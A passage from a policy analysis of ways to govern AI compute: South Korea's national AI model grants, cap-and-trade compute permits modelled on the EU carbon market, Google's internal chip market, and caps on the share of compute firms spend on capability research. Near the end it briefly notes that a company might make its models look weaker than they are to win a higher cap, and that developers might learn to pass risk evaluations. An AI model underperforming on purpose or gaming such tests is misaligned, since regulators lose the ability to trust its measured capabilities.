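The number of chips per team roughly doubled in a year, from 512 B200s to about 1,000, while training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold, so a team could pass every review and still fall behind. The two finalists are to have 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027, with no further increase. Even so, renting the third-stage chips for six months costs about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion in total, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. That is more than half of the original budget for the whole project.

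In October 2026 the government announced a separate programme for frontier models instead of enlarging these grants further. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that it will invest 4.7 trillion won, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. Participating companies must match the money. Ryu said the government had considered either giving competing companies more chips or pooling everything in one effort, and that the companies themselves thought reaching the frontier required pooling. The finalists may join the new programme or adapt their models for particular industries.

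The remaining review has also changed. Lee (2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*) reports that the ministry now expects to name the finalists in February 2027 instead of by the end of 2026. The teams must finish their models by the end of January. In early November the ministry was discussing blind testing with the teams, and on 26 November the agency that runs the reviews was still revising the system, according to 이 (2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"*).

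Officials call the criteria a "moving target" and say they will set them with the three remaining companies. Updating the tests makes sense, but these companies have a stake in what the criteria are. All three scored below Motif on the AAII, and an employee of one has argued for giving benchmarks less weight, as 서 (2026) reported in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*.

### What the results say about enlarging grants

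South Korea has shown that a government can enlarge and end large compute grants on a timetable of months, and reopen a place when a team leaves. The project does not establish whether the larger grants produced better models. Its review scores do not measure progress, because the ministry replaced several of the benchmarks between the two reviews. LG's score fell from 90.2 points to 69.0, but this does not mean that its model got worse.

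The ministry also kept no surviving team on its old allocation for comparison. If the three teams' models improve by February, the cause could be the extra chips, better methods, the companies' own money or the reviewers' choice of strong teams. The closest comparisons are Motif, which scored within five points of every survivor and now has to work without the grant, and Trillion Labs, which narrowly missed the place that Motif won. Two start-ups are too few to separate the effect of compute from everything else that affects a young company.

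A programme with more holders could measure the effect of a larger tranche by adapting the lottery that UKRI uses for proposals of similar quality. It would draw lots among teams with nearly equal review scores, give the winners the larger tranche, keep the others at their existing level and test all the models on the same benchmarks a stage later. South Korea is too late to do this because it has three teams left, but a public programme that makes hundreds of small awards could start at its next round.

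## Distributing and trading compute permits under a total cap

In South Korea, officials decided how many chips each team would get. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator limits only the total, and developers buy and sell permits to settle how much each one gets. A developer can increase its entitlement whenever another is willing to sell, and no reviewer has to judge which of them needs the compute more. No government has tried this with compute, so the evidence comes from proposals, the EU's carbon market and a market that Google runs for its own teams.

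### How cap-and-trade works

The regulator first sets a total cap on the compute developers can use. Suppose the cap is 100 units a year, where one unit is 10²⁴ FLOP. The regulator issues 100 permits for one unit each, then gives them away or auctions them. In this example, it gives 50 each to two developers, A and B.

Developer A could use 70 units and would earn $4 million from each extra unit. Developer B could give up 20 units of low-value work at a cost of $1 million each. If B sells A 20 permits at $2 million each, A gains $40 million after paying for them and B gains $20 million. Total use stays at 100 units, and the regulator doesn't have to find out what either company's work is worth.

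At the end of the year, each developer must hold a permit for every unit of compute it used. Developers can usually bank leftover permits, meaning save them for later years. Banking steadies the price, because companies save permits when they are cheap and use them when they are expensive. But banking is riskier for compute than for carbon. A permit for a tonne of carbon dioxide still covers one tonne after two years in the bank, but a developer that banks a permit for 10²⁴ FLOP will be able to train a more capable model with it by then, because training methods improve. A developer could also save several years of permits for one very large training run. A cap meant to prevent dangerous models should therefore let permits expire.

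A developer that uses more compute than its permits cover pays a fine. If the fine is lower than the price of the missing permits, developers will pay it and ignore the cap. Even a large fine comes too late once a developer has trained a dangerous model, so a cap meant for safety also needs a way to stop a training run.

### A proposal for inference

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for inference under a total cap. They leave out training because they think a cap on all AI development would be unrealistic and would damage research. Each year a regulator would give companies above a certain size a number of allowances to run models for customers, measured in units of power such as one megawatt. The allowances would be free, since companies that had to pay might move abroad. The main aims are to cut emissions and give smaller, more efficient companies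 allowances to sell, rather than to prevent dangerous models.

Carbon markets use two formulas to hand out free permits. Grandfathering gives each company a fraction of its past use:

A = γ × H

Grandfathering sets a company's allowance at A = γH, where H is its use in a past period and γ (gamma) is a factor between 0 and 1 that the regulator lowers over time. With γ at 0.9, a company that used 100 megawatts receives 90. A newcomer has no past use and receives nothing. The allowance also becomes outdated quickly in a fast-growing industry. OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts grew about 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, so grandfathering from the 2023 figure would have covered only about a tenth of its 2025 capacity. Companies that anticipate the base period can also inflate their use during it, as New Zealand's fishers probably did with their catches.

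Benchmarking gives each company what it would need if it met a standard of efficiency:

A = O × B × C

In a carbon market, O is the company's output, such as tonnes of steel, and B is the emissions allowed per tonne. Existing carbon markets set B at 90 per cent of average efficiency or at the level of the best tenth of producers. Bornstein and Bedi use the company's FLOP as O and watts per FLOP as B. (Watts measure a rate, so O has to be in FLOP per second for the units to match.) C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that broke the rules the year before.

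Suppose two companies each do as much inference as 10,000 H100s. One uses H100s and draws 14.5 megawatts, while the other uses GB200s and draws 9.9, based on the power figures given earlier for whole data centres. If the benchmark allows 12 megawatts for that amount of work and C is 1, both receive 12 megawatts of allowances. The company with H100s must buy another 2.5, and the company with GB200s can sell 2.1.

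This would be an incentive to save power. It is less clear that small companies and academics would benefit, as Bornstein and Bedi hope. The largest companies tend to get the newest chips first, and Google has already cut its emissions per prompt more than 30-fold, so it might well have allowances to sell. A university laboratory below the size limit would be outside the system and have none to sell.

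Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge that regulation can slow growth and innovation, with compliance costs falling hardest on small firms, and that a country that restrains its own AI industry may lose ground to rivals. They respond that the incentives can be mild, and they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed more efficient methods while export controls limited its access to chips.

### Would companies use less compute?

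Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company in their system uses fewer FLOP than it otherwise would. In their model, a company chooses the number of FLOP, *x*, that gives it the highest value of

−x⁻ᵏ − ax

The term x⁻ᵏ is the model's error, which falls as the company uses more compute, and *k* sets how fast it falls. The cost of each FLOP is *a*. Without permits, the company's best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

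When it can also buy or sell the right to use a FLOP at a price *b*, its best choice becomes

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller because *b* is positive. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, use falls from 10 to about 3.0, in arbitrary units.

The result does not depend on the size of the free allowance. Even a company with a generous allowance gives up *b*, the price of the permit it could have sold, whenever it uses a FLOP. A fixed free allowance therefore discourages use as much as an auction does, and the choice between them mainly determines who gets the money.

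However, the model takes the price as given and does not include the other side of each trade. Bornstein and Bedi find that a company with a large enough allowance ends up better off than without the system. With the values above, a company allowed 10 FLOP would use about 3 and sell 7. But if every company were in this position, there would be no buyers, so the price would fall to zero and each company would go back to using 10. A price of 0.1 can last only if the regulator issues about 3 FLOP of permits for each such company, so the reduction comes from the cap, and trading determines which companies make it.

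### When using compute earns permits

The proof also assumes a constant allowance, but under the benchmark formula the allowance rises with use. Bornstein and Bedi do not work out the consequences, so the following calculation extends their model and is not a result from their paper.

Suppose each FLOP a company uses earns it β (beta) FLOP of allowance. Under the benchmark formula, β = B × C / E, where E is the company's own power use per FLOP. Using one more FLOP takes one FLOP of allowance and brings back β, so the net cost in permits is b(1 − β). The full price of a FLOP falls from a + b to a + b(1 − β), and the company's best choice is

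x = (k/(a + b(1−β)))^(1/(k+1))

The table uses the same values as before. The last column assumes that the allowance depends on average use over the previous two years and that the company values a permit 10 per cent less for each year it has to wait.

| Allowance earned per FLOP used (β) | FLOP used if the allowance adjusts at once | FLOP used with a two-year lagged average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed allowance) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
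| 0.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 1.05 | 14.1 | 7.3 |

At β = 1 the company uses as much compute as it would without the system, and above 1 it uses more. In the hardware example, β is 0.83 for the company with H100s and 1.21 for the one with GB200s. At these prices, the GB200 company would profit from every extra FLOP, even a useless one, because it would earn more allowance than it used. The formula would still push companies to use less power per FLOP, but it would do little to make them use fewer FLOP.

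A regulator could keep the total within the cap by scaling down all allowances whenever total claims exceeded it. The permit price would then have to be higher to limit use. Holding use at 3.0 with β at 0.9 would require a price of 1.0 instead of 0.1, and with β at 1, no price would be high enough.

A lagged average weakens the incentive to run up use because the reward comes later, but the effect depends on how much companies discount later rewards. If they can bank permits and expect the price to rise by 10 per cent a year, waiting costs them nothing and the last two columns become the same. A lag also leaves growing companies short of permits. If a company's use grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity does, the average of its previous two years is only about a fifth of its current use.

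### How the EU adjusts free allowances

The EU's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, adjusts a factory's free allowances when its output rises or falls. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1842* (2019), authorities check every year how the factory's average output over the previous two calendar years compares with the historical level used to set its original allowance. If the average is more than 15 per cent above or below that level, the allowance changes by the same percentage from the following year.

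Suppose a factory with a historical output of 100,000 tonnes makes 112,000 tonnes one year and 124,000 the next. Its average is 118,000, so its free allowance rises by 18 per cent. If the average then reaches 119,000, the allowance stays the same, because it changes again only when the average moves into another 5 per cent band. At 122,000, the allowance becomes 22 per cent larger than the original. If the average falls back to within 15 per cent of the historical level, the original allowance returns. Independent verifiers check the output figures, and a factory that closes loses its allowance.

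The 15 per cent threshold saves paperwork but makes allowances jump when a developer crosses it. In a compute scheme with the same rule, a developer with a historical level of 1,000 units and a two-year average of 1,140 could run 22 more units of pointless jobs, raising its average to 1,151 and its next annual allowance by 151 units. Adjusting only for growth beyond 15 per cent would remove the jump, because the same developer would gain just one unit. The threshold would also filter out few adjustments in AI, because at 3.3-fold growth a year, a developer's use rises by 15 per cent in about six weeks. Nearly every large developer would therefore need an adjustment every year.

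In the EU, a new factory's free allowance in each of its first two calendar years depends on its output that year. This solves grandfathering's problem with newcomers, but in a compute scheme the same rule would give them the strongest reason to inflate their use, because they would be rewarded without a lag.

The part of the EU's permit rules most useful for compute covers factories whose allowances depend on the heat or fuel they use. Such a factory could get more permits by wasting fuel, just as a developer could get more by wasting FLOP. The 2019 rules let the authorities refuse an increase in permits unless the factory could show that it came from higher production. For allowances from 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/772* (2025) replaced this case-by-case test with a formula. The authorities now multiply the factory's output of each product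 by the fuel it used per unit in the past, so burning more or less fuel per tonne no longer changes how many permits the factory gets.

A compute scheme could do the same by multiplying the number of tasks a developer completes for customers by its past FLOP per task. A developer that doubled its FLOP per task would gain nothing. But tasks are much less uniform than tonnes of steel. A developer that let its model reason for longer might be wasting compute or giving better answers, and one that split long tasks into short ones would seem to have done more. A regulator would have to define standard tasks and revise them often.

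The EU also withholds 20 per cent of certain companies' allowances if they have not carried out the recommendations of an energy audit, and restores that share for the remaining years once they prove that they have. A compute regulator could withhold a similar share until a developer completed a safety test.

### Setting and moving the total

The carbon market struggled at first because its cap was too high. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, recounts that regulators issued too many permits, the price crashed and critics declared the experiment dead. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47 per cent, partly because governments also subsidised renewable power.

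Over-allocation would be easier to repeat with compute because forecasts are much less certain. If a regulator issued permits for 3.3-fold annual growth and use grew only 2.5-fold, after two years there would be 74 per cent more permits than anyone needed. The price would be close to zero and the cap would restrain nobody. If the regulator instead planned for 2.5-fold growth and demand grew 3.3-fold, permits would cover only 57 per cent of what developers wanted to use after two years. An annual revision would help, but it would make companies less sure what a banked permit was worth.

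The EU deals with surpluses through a reserve that takes emissions permits off the market when too many are in circulation. It also lowers the cap each year by a set percentage of a fixed baseline. Both measures are under political pressure. In July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing the yearly reduction, due to be 4.4 per cent from 2028, to 3.7 per cent for 2031–2035 and 1.7 per cent for 2036–2040, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). Over those ten years, the reductions would total 27 per cent of the baseline instead of 44. The Commission also proposed extending free allowances beyond 2030 and halving the rate at which the reserve takes in permits, from 24 to 12 per cent.

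The formulas for free permits attract lobbying too. EU governments approved new benchmarks in June only after the Commission promised to review its method and give industry more free allowances (Makuch, 2026, *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*). The July proposal would make 80 per cent of a company's free allowances depend on a decarbonisation plan. Three diplomats described such conditions as the main source of friction between member states (Makuch, 2026, *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul*). By November, Euronews was warning that the changes put the EU's 2040 climate target at risk (*EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*, 2026). A compute regulator should expect similar pressure on its benchmark, its assistance factors and its cap, from fewer and much richer companies.

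A cap can also rise by formula. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a deal between the United States, China and other countries, includes permits for computing hardware and robots. According to the terms quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, participating countries would let their total production of robots and compute grow at most fourfold a year, and by 2032 the US cap would be 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. The compute figure is more than 300 times the world's stock of AI computing power in January 2026. Fourfold growth is faster than the present rate, so this cap would limit production only if AI-run factories sped it up, as the scenario assumes.

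The reviewer expects the division between countries to be the hardest part to negotiate. China would lose its lead in robots under a per-person limit, while the United States would object to a limit based on existing numbers. The United States leads in AI chips, so each country would probably make the argument there that the other makes about robots.

The first distribution can also transfer enormous wealth. In the scenario, a robot permit costs around $200,000, which would make the US allocation worth $16 trillion. If the government gave the permits away, their first holders would receive that sum. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) include state-issued compute permits in a survey of ways to share the gains from automation. They conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality spread the income from capital, including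 compute and robots, across the population. By that standard, auctioning the permits and giving the proceeds to the public would be better than giving free permits to existing companies.

### Risk-weighted permits

Christoph, writing for the World Economic Forum in February 2026, proposes a cap on training compute that accounts for each developer's safety practices. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which training runs were high-stakes, then limit the total compute for all such runs in a given period. Developers would need permits in proportion to their compute, multiplied by a risk factor based on independent evaluations, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the system, and auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that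 lack them.

Christoph gives no numbers, so the figures here are hypothetical. If a run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and permits cost $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer with a factor of 0.8 would pay $80 million and one with a factor of 1.5 would pay $150 million. The second developer would save money by spending less than $70 million on better safeguards, provided they lowered its factor to 0.8.

Because the cap applies to weighted compute, the physical total can change. A cap of 10²⁷ weighted FLOP would allow 1.25 × 10²⁷ actual FLOP if every developer had a factor of 0.8, and about half as much if every factor were 1.5. That is sensible if the evaluations measure risk well. If they do not, developers can raise the total by learning to pass the tests. Banks similarly need more capital for riskier loans, and Christoph treats this as evidence that regulators can manage the problem. But bank regulators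 eventually added a minimum capital ratio that ignores the risk weights, because they did not fully trust the weights. A compute regulator could likewise keep a second cap on unweighted FLOP.

Another difficulty is that the developer needs its permits before training, when there is no model to evaluate. The regulator could base the factor on the developer's security and on its previous model, then test the new one and require extra permits if the result was worse than expected. The compute would already have been used by then, so the regulator would have to take the extra permits from the developer's next run or delay the model's release.

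Christoph concedes that compute is not itself harmful, and that permits could be only one part of AI governance, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He also expects disputes about which runs are high-stakes, attempts to split work to stay below the threshold, and a danger that monitoring becomes government surveillance of private research. He replies that carbon markets and bank regulation had similar faults, and that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". That argument is reasonable for carbon, because each tonne avoided does some good. It is less convincing for AI if most of the danger comes from a few very large runs, since a rich enough developer could still buy the permits for those runs.

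### Google's internal market

The largest working market in compute allocates Google's AI chips among its teams. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which assigns several hundred thousand chips, mostly for training. It covers a double-digit percentage of Google's AI chips, has thousands of daily users and has allocated billions of chip-hours.

Under the older method, which Google still uses for some chips, planners give each team a fixed quota every three or six months. In the marketplace, senior managers decide how much purchasing power each business unit has, and each unit divides its share among its teams as an income of credits. An automated bidder spends each team's credits according to the team's list of priorities. About once a minute, the system sets the price of each type of chip so that demand equals supply. A team receives the number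 of chips it wants or the number its bid covers, whichever is smaller.

Suppose 100 chips are available. Team A wants 80 and bids 60 credits, team B wants 60 and bids 20, and team C wants 20 and bids 40. At a price of one credit per chip, they receive 60, 20 and 20, which uses up the supply. If Google then takes back 20 chips to serve customers, the price rises to 1.33 credits. Team A drops to 45 chips and team B to 15, while team C keeps all 20 because its bid still covers them. Under fixed quotas, a manager would have had to decide which team would lose chips.

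Varying the price also lets teams show when they need compute most. Sivan and colleagues give an example with two teams and two periods, with two chips available in each period. One team has urgent work in the first period and the other in the second. Under a system that counts only chip-hours, their requests look the same, so each team gets one chip in each period. With prices, each team can save its credits for its urgent period and use both chips then, which nearly doubles the value both get.

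Sivan and colleagues compare two pools of the same popular chip, each with hundreds of thousands of units. On average, jobs occupied 93 per cent of the chips in the marketplace pool and 75 per cent in the pool with fixed quotas. The difference is greater for work the company had chosen to prioritise. Subtracting the jobs that only filled spare capacity (about 6 per cent of the marketplace's chips and 33.5 per cent of the other pool's) leaves about 87 per cent and 42 per cent for prioritised work.

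The marketplace also put idle reserves to use. Google keeps spare chips for surges in customer traffic and receives new ones before their official start date. The marketplace could borrow these chips because it can return them within minutes, and they added at least a quarter to its capacity throughout a ten-week period. When a new type of chip arrived, teams moved to it because it was cheap, without instructions from management, and its price soon approached that of the older type.

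The system also has drawbacks. Teams have no guaranteed quota, and their jobs are interrupted somewhat more often than under fixed quotas. In about 10 per cent of cases, a team has enough company-wide quota but the chips in its location are busy. To prevent large price swings, the system accepts a bid only if the team could sustain it for two hours.

### What a company's market can show about a public one

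The occupancy figures are an uncertain measure of the marketplace's effect, even inside Google. Sivan and colleagues did not assign teams to the pools at random. The marketplace suits jobs that can stop and restart, which fill gaps more easily under any system.

A public market would also lack several conditions that help Google's market work. Google's managers can settle disputes because the teams are supposed to share the aim of maximising value to the company. They can also give an important team more credits if its bids are too low. Google's business units pay real money for their purchasing power, but the company decides how much each receives. In a public permit market, a wealthy developer could outbid a laboratory with more valuable research, and no manager could correct the result.

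Cheating would also be harder to control in a public market. Sivan and colleagues describe how a team could raise prices for everyone by requesting chips for a job designed to fail immediately, since teams pay only for jobs that run. Google's policies forbid employees from deliberately disrupting others, but competing companies would have a strong incentive to do so, and the cost of a permit might be small compared with the benefit of delaying a rival. The paper's proof that the market is efficient assumes that no participant is large enough to affect the price. With only a handful of frontier developers, a public market would meet that condition only if the regulator limited how many permits each could hold.

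The two kinds of market also serve different aims. Google wants every chip in use, but a regulator that caps training for safety has no reason to want every permit used. Google's results are therefore more relevant to public supercomputers, which share a limited supply among researchers. ACCESS already gives its users credits to exchange for time on different machines. If an hour on a machine took more credits when the machine was busy and fewer when it was idle, researchers with flexible work would have a reason to wait, and fewer hours would go to waste.

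## Limiting the share of a company's own compute spent on capability research

A permit market limits the total compute that all developers use, while a share limit applies to each company separately. The company may buy as many chips as it likes but may spend only a set percentage of its compute on capability research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. This includes training stronger models, testing new methods, producing training data and running AI agents that help with any of these.

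No government has imposed such a limit. The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*. It wants to slow frontier AI development, which it calls "pacing", because it expects AI systems to take over AI research soon, perhaps in 2027.

### Two minimums or one maximum

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that the US government set two minimum shares for how each frontier company uses its compute. For example, a company would have to use at least 70 per cent to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for "transparent" safety work, whose code and outputs it would have to publish with few exceptions. For a complete pause, the government could raise the customer minimum to 100 per cent.

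The two minimums leave at most 5 per cent for everything else, including chips that are idle or under repair. In the example the same group published in November, 7 per cent of a company's compute is idle, so the company could not meet both minimums even if it stopped all capability research. A law with minimums this high would have to exclude idle chips from the total.

In November Dean and Larsen proposed capping the share of its compute that a company can spend on capability research, for example at 15 per cent, and letting the company divide the rest. They illustrate the idea with a company before and after a milder reduction in that share, to about 20 per cent.

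| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards the capability share, since a company can train its next model on customers' questions and the current model's answers.

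Both versions take compute for safety mainly from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tests whether it should come from customers instead. Taking compute from customers doesn't delay new models. Taking it from research gives safety work more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. In Gan's main scenario, taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers once research uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's compute. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that includes free users and internal use. The threshold depends heavily on how Gan values customer services, so this is modest support for the proposals.

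Customers also have to be able to use the freed chips. Anthropic says that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, but also warns investors that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. If chips built for training work poorly for serving customers, a high customer minimum would leave some of those chips idle.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A share limit needs records that most companies do not yet keep. Dean and Larsen propose a procedure called verified compute allocation disclosures.

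The company first logs every workload, with its GPU-hours, chip type and time window. For each research job, it also records the owner, code and datasets, and links the job to any agents or further jobs it started. For customer requests, it records the account, model, number of tokens and whether the result feeds into training. It then converts the GPU-hours to H100-equivalents.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads into capability and non-capability work, and the company estimates its idle compute. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the resulting shares, its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with more weight given to those that use more compute. An outside auditor then checks the disclosure against the records.

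Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has legal consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that California already requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation.

They concede that the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would put companies under pressure to hide or misclassify work. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even then. A regulator would need to know whether that means six points of the company's total compute or 6 per cent of the reported figure. If a company with a million chips reported using 150,000 of them (15 per cent) for capability research, the true number might be as high as 210,000 on the first reading, but at most about 159,000 on the second. The 6 per cent is also a forecast, because nobody has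 tried the procedure on a company with a reason to cheat.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game. He would follow them with safety tests that a company must pass before going further, and with limits on the speed of progress itself.

Anthropic has tried this accounting on itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Dean and Larsen's "before" example has almost the same ratio, with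 4 points of non-capability research out of 68. But Anthropic's figure relied on best-effort labels, and Gan notes that the company plans its compute as a single pool and does not assess it workload by workload, so an auditor would have to wait for better logs.

### A fixed percentage of a growing fleet

Suppose a company has chips equivalent to one million H100s and spends 64 per cent of them on capability research. A 15 per cent cap cuts its research fleet from 640,000 to 150,000. If the whole fleet then triples every year, the research fleet is back at 640,000 when

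0.15 × 3ᵗ = 0.64

which gives *t* ≈ 1.3 years, or about 16 months.

Tripling each year is an assumption, and recent growth has been somewhat faster. The world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate the company would recover in under 15 months. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose fourfold in a year, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gan. Spending and the chip fleet can grow at different rates, but if the fleet also grew fourfold a year, the company would recover in less than 13 months.

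The table compares the share limit with a cap fixed at 150,000 H100-equivalents, again assuming that the fleet triples every year.

| H100-equivalents | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Research, no limit (64%) | 640,000 | 1,920,000 | 5,760,000 |
| Research, 15% cap | 150,000 | 450,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Research, cap fixed at 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

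A share limit reduces research compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. To hold research compute at 150,000, a regulator would have to lower the limit to 5 per cent after one year and 1.7 per cent after two.

The share limit has practical advantages, however. The regulator doesn't need to decide how many chips are safe, and the company can keep expanding its service to customers. The company can also get more research compute by growing, but it has to find other uses for nearly six more chips for every one it adds to research. A fixed cap removes that option and would probably meet much stronger resistance as the gap between the company's fleet and its research allowance widened.

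### How long a delay the cap would buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems improving AI, by about a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. They also expect a year to be too little on its own, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

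The estimate assumes that the cap starts on time and that companies keep to it. Like any such estimate, it also depends on how fast the fleet grows and how strongly the pace of research depends on compute. Fleet growth alone sets a ceiling on the delay. With fourfold annual growth, a company that cuts its research share from 64 to 15 per cent returns to its earlier level of research compute after 12.6 months. From then on, its research compute is always what it would have been 12.6 months earlier without the cap. The company has also done some research in the meantime, so the delay must be shorter than 12.6 months. With threefold growth, the ceiling is just under 16 months. Dean and Larsen's estimate of a one-year delay is therefore close to the most that a constant 15 per cent cap could achieve for such a company, unless the cap also made it buy fewer chips.

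Gan's model gives a more exact figure because it specifies the missing assumptions. Without a cap, research takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, so halving the research share cuts the pace to 71 per cent. The time to finish, in months, is then

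T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/m)

where *m* is the square root of the new research share divided by the old one. Gan calculates that halving the research share causes a delay of 4.1 months, against 7.5 months if compute did not grow.

Gan's formula can also be applied to a cut from 64 to 15 per cent, though Gan does not work out this case. With *m* at 0.48, research takes about 27 months, a delay of nine months. If the cap were fixed at the initial number of research chips, the same assumptions would give about 65 months, a delay of almost four years. The exact numbers depend on the assumed square-root rule, but the large gap between the two kinds of cap comes from the growth of the fleet.

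A delay also has to come early enough to matter. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that one member of the AI Futures Project gives May 2027 as the median date for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, and the others give dates later in 2027. If these forecasts are right, a cap that began in the summer might come after much of the acceleration it was meant to slow.

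The main alternative is a deployment lag, under which a company may use only models several months old for its own AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would prefer to have both. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when AI systems do most of the research. A lag is therefore a sensible complement to a share limit, whose effect fades as the company's total compute grows.

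### Who may change the percentage, and on what evidence

A constant percentage allows more research every month, so the power to change it matters as much as the starting figure. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes fixed limits, such as a 10 per cent cap, from limits that apply only when a risk assessment or capability threshold calls for them. Limits that officials adjust as they see fit, without announcing a rule beforehand, fall between the two.

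In the August proposal, the government would adjust the minimum shares according to measured capability. It might use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, and add private tests that developers cannot prepare for. Outside evaluators could test models inside the companies as well as released ones, which is essential because the models that speed up research may never go on sale. A high score would change the minimum share but would not itself break a rule, so this approach differs from a direct limit on capability or perplexity.

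For example, a regulator might announce that it will cut the cap by 25 per cent whenever the index rises faster than planned over three months. If the company's fleet triples every year, its research compute grows by about 32 per cent a quarter under a constant cap. Meeting the trigger in four consecutive quarters would lower the cap from 15 per cent to 4.7 per cent but leave the company with only slightly less research compute than it started with. A regulator that wanted a larger reduction would need to make larger cuts to the cap.

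The measurements also have weaknesses. They arrive after the company has used the compute. They do not separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods, so progress might continue after a cut. A company that wants a higher cap has a reason to make its models look weak, so evaluators would need to check that the models were performing at their full ability.

Getting access to the evidence is also difficult. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside assessors could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable concern about publication, but a regulator could hardly defend changing the cap based on evidence it had not seen, so it would need confidential access to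 the full record.

California may have to settle these matters first. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap the percentage of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research from April 2027. The bill leaves the percentage blank. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps quarterly. The office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options before acting, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

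The AI Futures Project advised on the bill through one of the bill's sponsors and supports it, but Lifland and colleagues criticise its timetable. Companies would have to publish their compute shares, but independent verification would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit them. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its compute and exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, an exemption that will cover more capable models as methods improve. Congress might override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan discussion draft that would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

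Quarterly review is about the right interval, given how fast research compute grows. But if the regulator must make findings before every reduction, the company benefits from delay and litigation, because its research fleet keeps growing in the meantime. A law could instead lower the percentage on a published schedule and let the regulator slow or reverse the cuts when the evidence supports it. Increases should also come in steps, because removing a 15 per cent cap all at once would let the company in the example more than quadruple its research compute overnight.

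### Telling safety work from capability work

Much safety research also makes models more useful. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more capable. A company could therefore classify a lot of capability research as safety research.

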